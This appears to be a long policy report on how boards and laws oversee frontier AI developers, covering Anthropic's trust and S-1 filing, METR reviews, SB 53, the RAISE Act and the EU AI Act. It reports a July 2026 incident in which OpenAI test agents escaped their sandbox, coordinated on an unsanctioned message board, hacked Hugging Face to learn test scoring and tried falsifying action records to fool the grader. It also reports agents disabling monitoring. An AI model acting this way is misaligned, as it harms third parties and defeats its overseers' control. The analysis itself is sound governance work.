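A separate body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, chooses most of Anthropic's directors. Its trustees can also remove those directors and have no financial interest in Anthropic, according to the company's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed two days before its shares began trading. The seven co-founders together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the remaining directors. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026)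 reports that the trust can also stop some of the company's decisions.

The trust has not always used its power to choose directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board fell vacant in May 2026 and was still empty on October 7. For about five months, the board had three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, so the trust's directors, who were meant to hold a majority, could not outvote the others. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break most ties.

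Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. In October its members were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Neither has built AI systems. But Narasimhan is a doctor whose company has to prove its products are safe before selling them, and that background may prepare him better to judge safety tests than a general career in technology would.

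The trustees' backgrounds are mixed too. Their chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health. The most recent appointee, Chris Stubbs, is a Harvard astrophysicist (Kahn, 2026). Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows AI safety, calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body in his close reading of Anthropic's S-1.

Google DeepMind has no independent board. It sought more autonomy from Google for years, but the *Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had ended the talks. Under the February 2025 version of DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, if a model reaches a warning level for a dangerous capability, councils made up of Google's own people review the response plan. The board above them is Alphabet's, which is also responsible for search, advertising and cloud computing.

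xAI is in a similar position inside SpaceX. Its August 2025 *Risk Management Framework* planned to make particular employees the "owners" of particular risks. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, also controls its shareholder vote, so a director who wanted to overrule him would depend on him to stay on the board. SpaceX moved its incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024, which makes Delaware's case law on oversight less relevant to its directors. Texas has since allowed listed companies to block derivative suits by shareholders who own less than 3% of the shares.

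| Developer | Who chooses most of the directors | Who reviews dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation | Foundation committee that can halt a release |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Management, with a board committee on safety and risk |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders (its directors and officers hold most of the votes) | Internal councils |
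| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders, with Musk in control | Management |

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

On November 17, 2023, four of the six directors of OpenAI's nonprofit removed Sam Altman as chief executive. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" but gave no details. Five days later OpenAI agreed to take him back, and three of the four left the board.

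One of them, Helen Toner, said on the *TED AI Show* podcast in May 2024 that the directors had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told them he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given them inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Keach Hagey described an example in the *Wall Street Journal* in 2025. Altman had told the board that a safety panel run jointly with Microsoft had approved three new GPT-4 features, but when Toner asked for the paperwork, she found approval for only one.

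OpenAI's later leaders give a different account. The law firm WilmerHale investigated for the new board, and in March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of its conclusions but not the full report. WilmerHale found that the previous board had removed Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also concluded that his conduct did not require his removal. Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined the board after the crisis, wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming".

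These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Both sides agree that the directors no longer trusted what Altman told them, but they disagree about whether the directors had good grounds. Separating trust from safety is odd, though, because a board that learns about dangers mainly from its chief executive can't oversee safety if it doesn't believe him, even if it has no particular danger in mind.

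The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they could not make the decision last. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many also stood to gain from a planned sale of their shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. If the directors had held out, they might have been left with almost no staff, while their former employees built the same models at Microsoft, where no nonprofit would oversee them.

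The directors probably made this worse by explaining so little. Staff and investors might have reacted differently to a documented account of misleading statements about safety approvals. Even so, dismissing a popular chief executive is so drastic that a board can rarely do it. A committee's power to delay one model is narrower but easier to use, because few engineers would resign over a six-week wait.

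Mowshowitz reads the filing as giving Anthropic's founders and employees, acting together, the formal power to overrule the trust. This could protect the company from trustees who stray from their purpose, but it would give that power to the people with the most money and work invested in the models.

### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports on the risks of its own systems. In the first, from 2025, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models sabotaging its work was "very low but not negligible". According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared unredacted drafts of that report with METR. It did so again for a report on a later model, which METR (2026) reviewed in March.

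METR has been more critical on how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because if a developer's models do much of the work of building their successors, its staff may have less time to find problems and may understand less about what they are building. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its claims about this risk. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about how people used its models. METR objected to the survey's sample size, wording and lack of detail in the questions, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the other evidence was not public.

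On November 5, 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, its own estimate based on internal data. It found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review that month, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

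A director who relied on the August report would have had too reassuring a picture of one of the company's central risks. Questioning the managers who wrote it might not have helped, because they may have believed it. But even without technical knowledge, the director could have seen that an independent group disagreed and asked both sides to explain why.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that publishing it could accelerate other developers. That worry is reasonable, since describing how AI speeds up research partly explains how to achieve the same speedup. But the redactions mean that investors and outside researchers have to take METR's word for much of the finding. Directors can ask for the full version, though Anthropic doesn't seem to have disclosed whether they did.

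METR's reviews are also limited to what Anthropic agrees to show it, and after the 2025 pilot METR acknowledged that its methods would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says Anthropic has begun working with "embedded evaluators", outsiders with access like an employee's. They should be harder to mislead because they could notice things nobody had prepared for them.

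### The dismissals at OpenAI

A company's own safety researchers are often the people best placed to warn its board. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts.

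OpenAI says an investigation found that the three researchers had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse the company of putting its interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that how OpenAI communicated the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

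Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the messages and the policies. An AI developer needs rules about confidential information, especially if rivals or foreign governments want to steal it, and a safety researcher can break those rules like anyone else. But whoever was right, other researchers who find something alarming and aren't sure which policies cover it now have one more reason to say nothing.

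It matters whether the board's safety committee examined the dismissals before they took effect, because if managers can dismiss the people who check their work and tell the directors afterwards, the directors may lose a source of information without knowing what they would have learned from it. OpenAI does not appear to have disclosed what part the committee played.

### What Anthropic told investors

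Anthropic had to describe its risks and governance in a Form S-1, the registration statement a company files before it first sells shares to the public. Companies have a strong incentive to be thorough, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counted 94 pages of risks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that they include a dispute with the Pentagon as well as existential risks. Mowshowitz thought the company had still played down the danger by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most failures to control AI as ordinary engineering problems.

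The amendments to the filing are more specific than the list of risks. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for when AI is substantially speeding up the company's research, which can be crossed through either observed or expected acceleration. In *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 2, Anthropic warned that it might soon reach the threshold but said it had not found that any current model exceeded it, according to the Chinese-language report by 杨 (2026), *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. The company added that it had no plans to let its models design and build their successors without substantial human oversight.

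METR published its assessment three days later. On November 10 Anthropic amended the filing again to say it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The timing suggests that METR's assessment may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic was already evaluating the data on November 2 and might have reached the same conclusion anyway.

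Securities law gave the directors a personal reason to make accurate disclosures. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who buy shares in an offering can sue the directors if the registration statement contains a material misstatement, without having to show that the directors meant to mislead anyone. A director's main defence is to show that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement. That standard is much more demanding than the one in a Caremark claim, but directors could meet it by accurately disclosing a danger they had done nothing about.

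That incentive will also weaken, because the strict standard covers the documents used to sell shares, while investors who sue over later annual reports usually have to show intent or recklessness. Anthropic's first Form 10-K will have to describe how its board oversees cyber risk, but no rule will require the same for AI.

Few filings are comparable to Anthropic's. Parekh noted in October that OpenAI had also filed for an offering, but its draft is confidential. SpaceX is already public, but its investors are also buying a rocket and satellite business. Because an AI incident is less likely to be material to a company with other large businesses, SpaceX and Alphabet may tell investors less about their AI risks than Anthropic does, even if their models are just as dangerous.

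### Anthropic's delayed training run

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to better protect the model against theft and to improve its alignment, or how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from advancing its models to projects such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

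Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay, whereas most of the boards in the cyber cases acted after a breach or a crash. The company accepted the delay because of a danger that had not materialised, even though, by Amodei's account, the leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In October, Mowshowitz had understood the filing to mean that Anthropic would slow down only if the rest of the industry did.

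Forecasters at the AI Futures Project doubt that the six-week delay will achieve much. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, perhaps partly because smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The forecasters called the essay a step in the right direction but thought that making the risk very small would take years of slower development and an agreement with China.

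It is not clear who made the decision. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying "We recently decided" and mentions neither the board nor the trust. The directors may have ordered the delay, approved it or heard about it afterwards. Past practice suggests that management made the decision. Under the 2024 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the chief executive and another executive decided whether a model's safeguards were adequate, and then shared the decision with the board and the trust.

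If managers decided on the delay, it is good evidence that this chief executive will sometimes slow down for safety, but little evidence that the board could make a less willing chief executive do so. A board matters most when it disagrees with management, and the public record contains no clear case of such a disagreement since OpenAI's in 2023.

### Why boards might be unable to do this

A sceptic can accept everything in the companies' charters and still doubt that their directors can oversee catastrophic risk. With no record of past losses, directors can't tell whether their safeguards work. A hospital chain that improves its cybersecurity can see after a few years whether it has fewer breaches, but a developer that halves its chance of a catastrophe will most likely see none, just as it would if it had done nothing.

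This makes it hard to justify any particular delay. Suppose a developer is worth $2 trillion and a six-week delay would cost it $10 billion. Directors who count only shareholders' losses should accept the delay if it lowers the chance of a company-destroying accident by at least half a percentage point. If they also count $50 trillion of harm that the accident would do to everyone else, a reduction of about 0.02 percentage points is enough. But nobody could show them that the delay achieves either reduction, while the executive who wants to go ahead can show them real revenue figures.

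Directors also depend on management even more for AI risk than for cybersecurity. A board can hire dozens of different firms to test the company's network, but few outside groups can evaluate a leading AI model, and they need the developer's help. The best specialists often work for the company or one of its rivals. Directors without cyber expertise often don't realise what they are missing, and this problem is probably worse for AI, because even experts disagree about which test results are worrying.

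Commercial pressure may be the sceptic's best argument. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic had committed to spend $895.4 billion on computing power, about 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. Revenue has been growing fast, and a company with those commitments needs that growth to continue. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) himself warned that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom.

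Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it would lose to its rivals otherwise. If so, the business depends on the same acceleration that triggers the company's safety threshold, and directors who fully understood the warning could still see it as good news.

### What a board can require in advance

A board can prepare for a catastrophe without predicting it. Few directors would have predicted that OpenAI's agents would break into another company during a test, as they did in July 2026. But a board could already have ordered that whenever a system got out of its test environment, managers must stop the test and inform a committee within a day. Directors with no technical training can write a rule like that and check whether people follow it.

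One way to check is an internal audit. In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024), AI governance researcher Jonas Schuett proposes a permanent team that assesses how well the company manages its risks. The team would be independent of senior management and report directly to the board. It wouldn't manage the risks itself, so it wouldn't be assessing its own work.

Birch, the invented developer whose directors ignored a letter from an outside evaluator, has promised to run 20 safety tests before each release. An internal auditor could check that all 20 took place, that they used the version customers received, and that nobody changed the pass mark after seeing the results. The auditor could also trace what happened to the letter, and could do all this without knowing how likely a catastrophe is. These checks would catch people skipping a procedure because they are in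 a hurry, as many companies in EY's survey admitted doing.

Schuett argues that internal auditors would also give the board a more accurate picture of the risk and give whistleblowers someone to contact, but he concedes there is little empirical evidence for these benefits. They depend on auditors being able and willing to find problems, and audits cost money and slow people down. Schuett sees internal audit as one more layer of defence. A clean audit could also reassure directors too much, since a company can fully comply with the wrong procedures.

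The New York Stock Exchange requires its listed companies to have an internal audit function. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, proposed a similar rule in 2013 and withdrew it. Many Nasdaq companies have internal auditors anyway, but they mostly check accounts and ordinary controls. An AI developer's board would have to ask them to cover dangerous capabilities and hire people who could do it.

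Outside evaluators can test the models directly. If a board committee chooses the evaluators and receives their findings at the same time as management, managers can dispute a finding but can't keep it from the directors. Anthropic's experience with METR suggests that this arrangement would be worthwhile, because METR twice found problems in management's account of the same risk.

Safety staff need their own route to the board. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies asked in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, for an anonymous way to raise concerns with directors, regulators and an independent organisation. The dismissals at OpenAI suggest also giving the board a say in removing senior safety researchers. Professional standards for internal auditors already give the board a say in removing the chief auditor. Managers could still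 dismiss someone who had leaked secrets, but they would first have to show the directors their evidence.

All of this produces only information unless someone can stop a release. OpenAI's committee has that power, and a board can make it easier to use by deciding in advance what happens if nobody acts. Suppose Birch's rule had been that a serious finding from an evaluator blocks the release until the committee votes, with written reasons, to lift the block. After reading the letter in March, the directors could not have let the release go ahead by doing nothing. They would have had to approve, on the record, the release of a model with a known flaw, which is much harder than not acting and would be much easier for a court to judge later.

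The procedures address much of the sceptic's case. They make the board less dependent on management, and they work without a loss record because they respond to test results and broken rules, which are far more common than disasters. They do less to help the board understand the risks. Someone still has to decide which findings are serious, and a board without a member like Kolter would have to trust the evaluators.

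These procedures do least about commercial pressure. The directors who adopt an automatic block can also repeal it, and they are most likely to want to when a rival is about to launch. A developer can make repeal harder by putting the rule outside the directors' control, as OpenAI did in part with its commitments to two attorneys general. Amodei now wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and embedded evaluators at every leading developer. A legal requirement would help cautious boards most, because they could insist on the procedures without worrying that competitors would skip them.

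## What must AI developers already report, to whom and how fast?

AI developers already have some legal duties to report incidents, mostly to US state agencies and the European Commission, but these duties are new and narrow. When OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company in July 2026, California officials concluded that the state's reporting law did not apply.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report any "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Four kinds of event count:

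- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

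The law defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage. The SEC takes almost the opposite approach, counting harm to outsiders only if it affects the company.

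A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. If it finds an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The report need only give the date, a short, plain description of the incident, the reason it qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model. Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for reports, which the public can also use. The reports are exempt from California's public records law, though officials may pass them to the governor, the legislature or the federal government.

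Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send Cal OES confidential summaries, normally every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. These summaries might include near misses that don't qualify as critical safety incidents, but the law doesn't specifically require that.

Only the state attorney general can sue for violations. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so smaller developers must report but face no fine under SB 53 if they don't.

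SB 53 doesn't require a developer to tell its directors about an incident. But the larger developers must give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns about catastrophic risk. At least once a quarter, they must share those concerns and the company's responses with officers and directors, except those accused of wrongdoing. Directors could therefore learn of dangers that managers had left out of their presentations.

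The law also bans retaliation against safety staff who tell the attorney general, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company about serious dangers. That list does not include outside evaluators such as METR, so the ban might do little to help the safety researchers whom OpenAI fired in October after a dispute that involved communications with METR.

### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the final version of the state's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). According to an encyclopedia entry, *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the act's definition of a critical safety incident closely matches California's, and the act sets the same 24-hour limit when lives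 are in imminent danger.

Reports will go to New York's Department of Financial Services, according to the law firm Davis Polk. A new office there will also publish annual AI safety reports. eWEEK's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 had a broader definition. It included a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, and a critical failure of safety controls, as long as the event gave demonstrable evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, even if nobody had died or been injured. New York dropped most of that when it aligned its definition with California's.

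Illinois became the third state with such a law on July 6, 2026. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of whether a large developer is complying (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). According to Greenberg Traurig, the audits begin in 2028 and developers must publish a summary of the findings. The law also sets its own requirement to report critical safety incidents.

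Federal law could still displace all three. President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation in December 2025, days before New York's governor signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute by itself. The Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ban on state AI rules in July 2025, and Congress does not appear to have passed one since.

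Wilson Sonsini explains that California and New York would let developers follow an approved federal incident-reporting standard instead of the state's own. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also matched the state's requirements on risk assessments and audits.

### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay", and to national authorities where appropriate. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

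- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This is a much lower bar than California's. A single death could be enough, and so could serious property damage far below $1 billion.

The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic earned revenue for a full year at its rate in the third quarter of 2026, 3% would be about $2 billion.

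A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets specific deadlines, counted from when the developer learns that its model was involved. The developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It then sends updates every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and a final report within 60 days after that. Neither the Act nor the code requires anyone to publish these reports.

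The code gives boards a clearer role than the state laws do. A developer that signs it agrees to make a committee of its board, or another suitable independent body, responsible for overseeing the most serious risks. The EU has moved to postpone parts of the Act, mainly those on high-risk uses of AI such as hiring, but not these duties.

### How the AI laws compare with cyber reporting rules

Three other cyber rules are useful comparisons. Since 2022, US banking agencies have required banks to report serious computer incidents within 36 hours. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), passed the same year, will require operators in sectors such as energy and health care to report to the federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The EU's NIS2 directive covers important organisations in many sectors, including cloud providers.

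| Rule | What triggers a report | First report due | Who receives it | What the public sees | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Death or injury from weight theft or loss of control; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Cal OES; a suitable authority in emergencies | Yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | $1 million per violation |
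| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Almost the same as SB 53 | 72 hours; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | New York's Department of Financial Services | Yearly report | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious infrastructure disruption; breach of fundamental rights law | 2 to 15 days after learning of the model's involvement | EU AI Office; national authorities where appropriate | No publication required | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
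| Item 1.05 | A cyber incident that is material to investors | Four business days after deciding that it is material | SEC | The full report | No fixed amount |
| US banking rule | An incident that materially disrupts a bank's important operations, or probably will | 36 hours after the bank determines this | The bank's main federal regulator | Nothing | No specific fine; regulators' usual powers |
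| CIRCIA, apparently not yet in force | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours after reasonably believing an incident occurred; 24 hours after paying a ransom | CISA | Anonymised summaries | Subpoena, then court action |
| NIS2 | An incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption or considerable damage | 24 hours for a warning; 72 hours for a fuller report | National cyber authorities | Authorities may inform the public | At least €10 million or 2% of turnover for the most important organisations |

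CISA postponed its deadline for finishing the detailed CIRCIA rules from October 2025 to May 2026. The duty to report does not seem to be in force yet.

The cyber rules mostly require a report when an attack disrupts an organisation or exposes its data. The state AI laws generally require one only after someone has died or been injured, or damage has reached $1 billion. NIS2 has the lowest threshold, because an incident qualifies if it *could* cause severe disruption, even if none occurs. It is also the only rule in the table that clearly makes leaders answerable for the safety or security work itself. An organisation's management body must approve its cybersecurity measures, oversee them and take training, and EU countries must make it possible to hold that body's members liable for failures.

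Of the seven rules, only Item 1.05 makes the report itself public. The banking rule's deadline can be so short partly because the rule requires very little. A bank can comply with a phone call or an email and doesn't have to assess the damage first.

### The July 2026 break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. It had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, and it ran the models in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Some of the agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

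METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were trying to cheat on a test, and many had been given impossible tasks by mistake. METR thought they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. Some recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway.

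According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets but had not affected its other customer-facing models, data or applications. OpenAI acknowledged that the agents had also compromised parts of its own research systems.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down on its own. It announced the breach on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI did not connect the attack to its own testing until some days after Hugging Face had stopped it. OpenAI told the public on July 21, ten days after the attack began. A spokesperson said the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but KQED's article gives no dates. OpenAI does not appear to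 have disclosed when its directors found out.

OpenAI said in its July statement, quoted by Common Dreams, that it was sharing early findings partly to "help defenders understand what happened". More detail followed on August 26, when OpenAI and METR each published a report. METR's investigators had spent six days at OpenAI and seen more than a thousand unedited records of what agents did and how they reasoned.

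OpenAI limited the investigation, however. METR did not examine how the company had investigated the incident or what it planned to fix. The period METR could study began on June 26, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though METR said it knew of no important redactions beyond those noted in the report. METR stood by its conclusions but acknowledged that some of its judgment calls in drafting were influenced by concern that such a report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. An investigator who needs the company's permission to return is in a weaker position than one with a legal right of access.

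### Would any rule have required a report?

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" in SB 53. He is plainly right about three of the law's four categories, because nobody was hurt and the damage was nowhere near $1 billion. The agents did carry out a cyberattack and evade control, two kinds of conduct the law associates with catastrophe, but they did not cause enough harm.

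The deception category is less clear. SB 53 excludes only tests designed to provoke deception of the developer, and OpenAI's evaluation measured hacking skill, though KQED reports that the law expressly excludes this kind of evaluation. METR found that agents had researched how to falsify the records of their own actions to fool the system that scored the test. In about 7% of the records it evaluated, they had succeeded in some places, always on a small scale.

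A court would have to decide whether that system was part of OpenAI's "controls or monitoring", and whether the episode showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. One could argue that it did, because hundreds of agents cooperated in an attack on an outside company. OpenAI could reply that the falsification was minor and the damage small. Cal OES's view is the best guide to how the state would have applied the law, but Snow stated that view 16 days before METR published its findings.

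If New York's RAISE Act had been in force, the answer would probably have been the same as in California, because the two laws' definitions match so closely. The version that New York's legislature originally passed would probably have required a report, since the agents acted in ways nobody had asked for and the company's controls failed. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's SB 53, told Mission Local that SB 1047, an earlier and broader California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident.

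The EU rules come closest to requiring a report. OpenAI has signed the code, which expressly mentions cyberattacks in its five-day deadline. But a cyberattack may not count if it causes none of the harms in the Act's definition. The five datasets might matter here, because exposing personal data could breach EU laws that protect fundamental rights. It is also unclear how far the duty covers a model in internal testing. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released. Because these reports are confidential, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI sent one.

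Item 1.05 did not apply because OpenAI is a private company. If it had been public, the compromise of its own research systems would have counted as a cybersecurity incident, but the damage to Hugging Face would have mattered only through its effect on OpenAI. Executives could reasonably have disagreed about whether that effect was material, because the direct costs were probably tiny for a company of OpenAI's size but the lawsuits and damage to its reputation might not be.

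The banking rule was irrelevant. CIRCIA and NIS2 mainly concern attacks on an organisation's own systems, so Hugging Face would have been the more obvious company to report. It would have had to do so only if the rules covered it and the breach was serious enough. Its report could not have identified the attacker, because Hugging Face did not yet know who it was.

OpenAI announced the incident sooner than SB 53 would have required, even counting from the day the attack began. The main problem with leaving disclosure to the company was that OpenAI could choose which incidents to disclose, and outsiders had no list to compare its disclosures with. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar escapes within days, and that those did not trigger California's law either.

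### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. The main allegation is that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without necessary safeguards while misleading the public about safety (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta said the company's poor security practices made the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*).

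The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had voluntarily made only 27 of them public. Some of the others may have been trivial, and no court has yet tested the allegation. But the state seems to have learned about the undisclosed incidents by investigating, not from any routine report.

Bonta is suing under California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, so the state can win without showing that OpenAI failed to file a report under SB 53. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's practices, any profits from those practices, and $2,500 from each defendant for each violation of the unfair competition law. California courts can count violations by the number of people a company misled, so the total could be large given how many users OpenAI has.

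Another allegation may be closer to what SB 53 covers. Bonta noted that OpenAI reported in October that agents it used internally could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. If those agents were doing ordinary work, the law's exclusion for tests would not apply. The state would still have to show deception and a materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI said the suit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to address the problem since the attack, including by publishing technical and independent reports and strengthening its safeguards. He said OpenAI would keep working with the attorney general's office. Other developers have had similar incidents, but that is hardly a defence if OpenAI misled people about its own.

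The defendants include the OpenAI Foundation and the company it controls. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, but these agents escaped during internal testing, so this power might not have prevented the attack.

Several state attorneys general have also jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office (*Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

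### What official reports show so far

The state laws have not yet produced any public incident statistics. Cal OES will start publishing yearly summaries under SB 53 on or after January 1, 2027, and New York's reports will come later. The EU does not appear to have published any figures on serious incidents involving general-purpose models.

Readers may not learn much from California's first summary, which will combine only the incidents that Cal OES has reviewed and omit the developers' names. If it shows no incidents, they won't be able to tell whether nothing serious happened, serious events fell outside the definition, or developers failed to report them. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

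*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment review of how to implement SB 53, calls the law a critical first step but says California will need to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The governor's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. The law's yearly review covers its definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it applies to, but not its definition of a critical safety incident. Broadening that definition would probably take a new law. OpenAI, which opposed SB 1047 in 2024, has now asked California to strengthen SB 53.

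## What should AI incident disclosure copy from the cyber rules, and what should it avoid?

Healey (2026), in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, argues that governments should start with the decisions they want incident reports to inform, rather than with the deadline, where arguments about incident rules tend to start. Those decisions determine how soon a report has to arrive and what it has to contain.

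US agencies each design their own cyber rules. Healey cites a federal count of 22 agencies that require cyber incident reports, only three of which accept another agency's form. Companies in three critical industries told Congress's auditors that conflicting and redundant rules made their jobs much harder, according to Geller (2026), in *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Global Cyber Incident Reporting* asks authorities to explain why they need the information and how they will use it to reduce risk.

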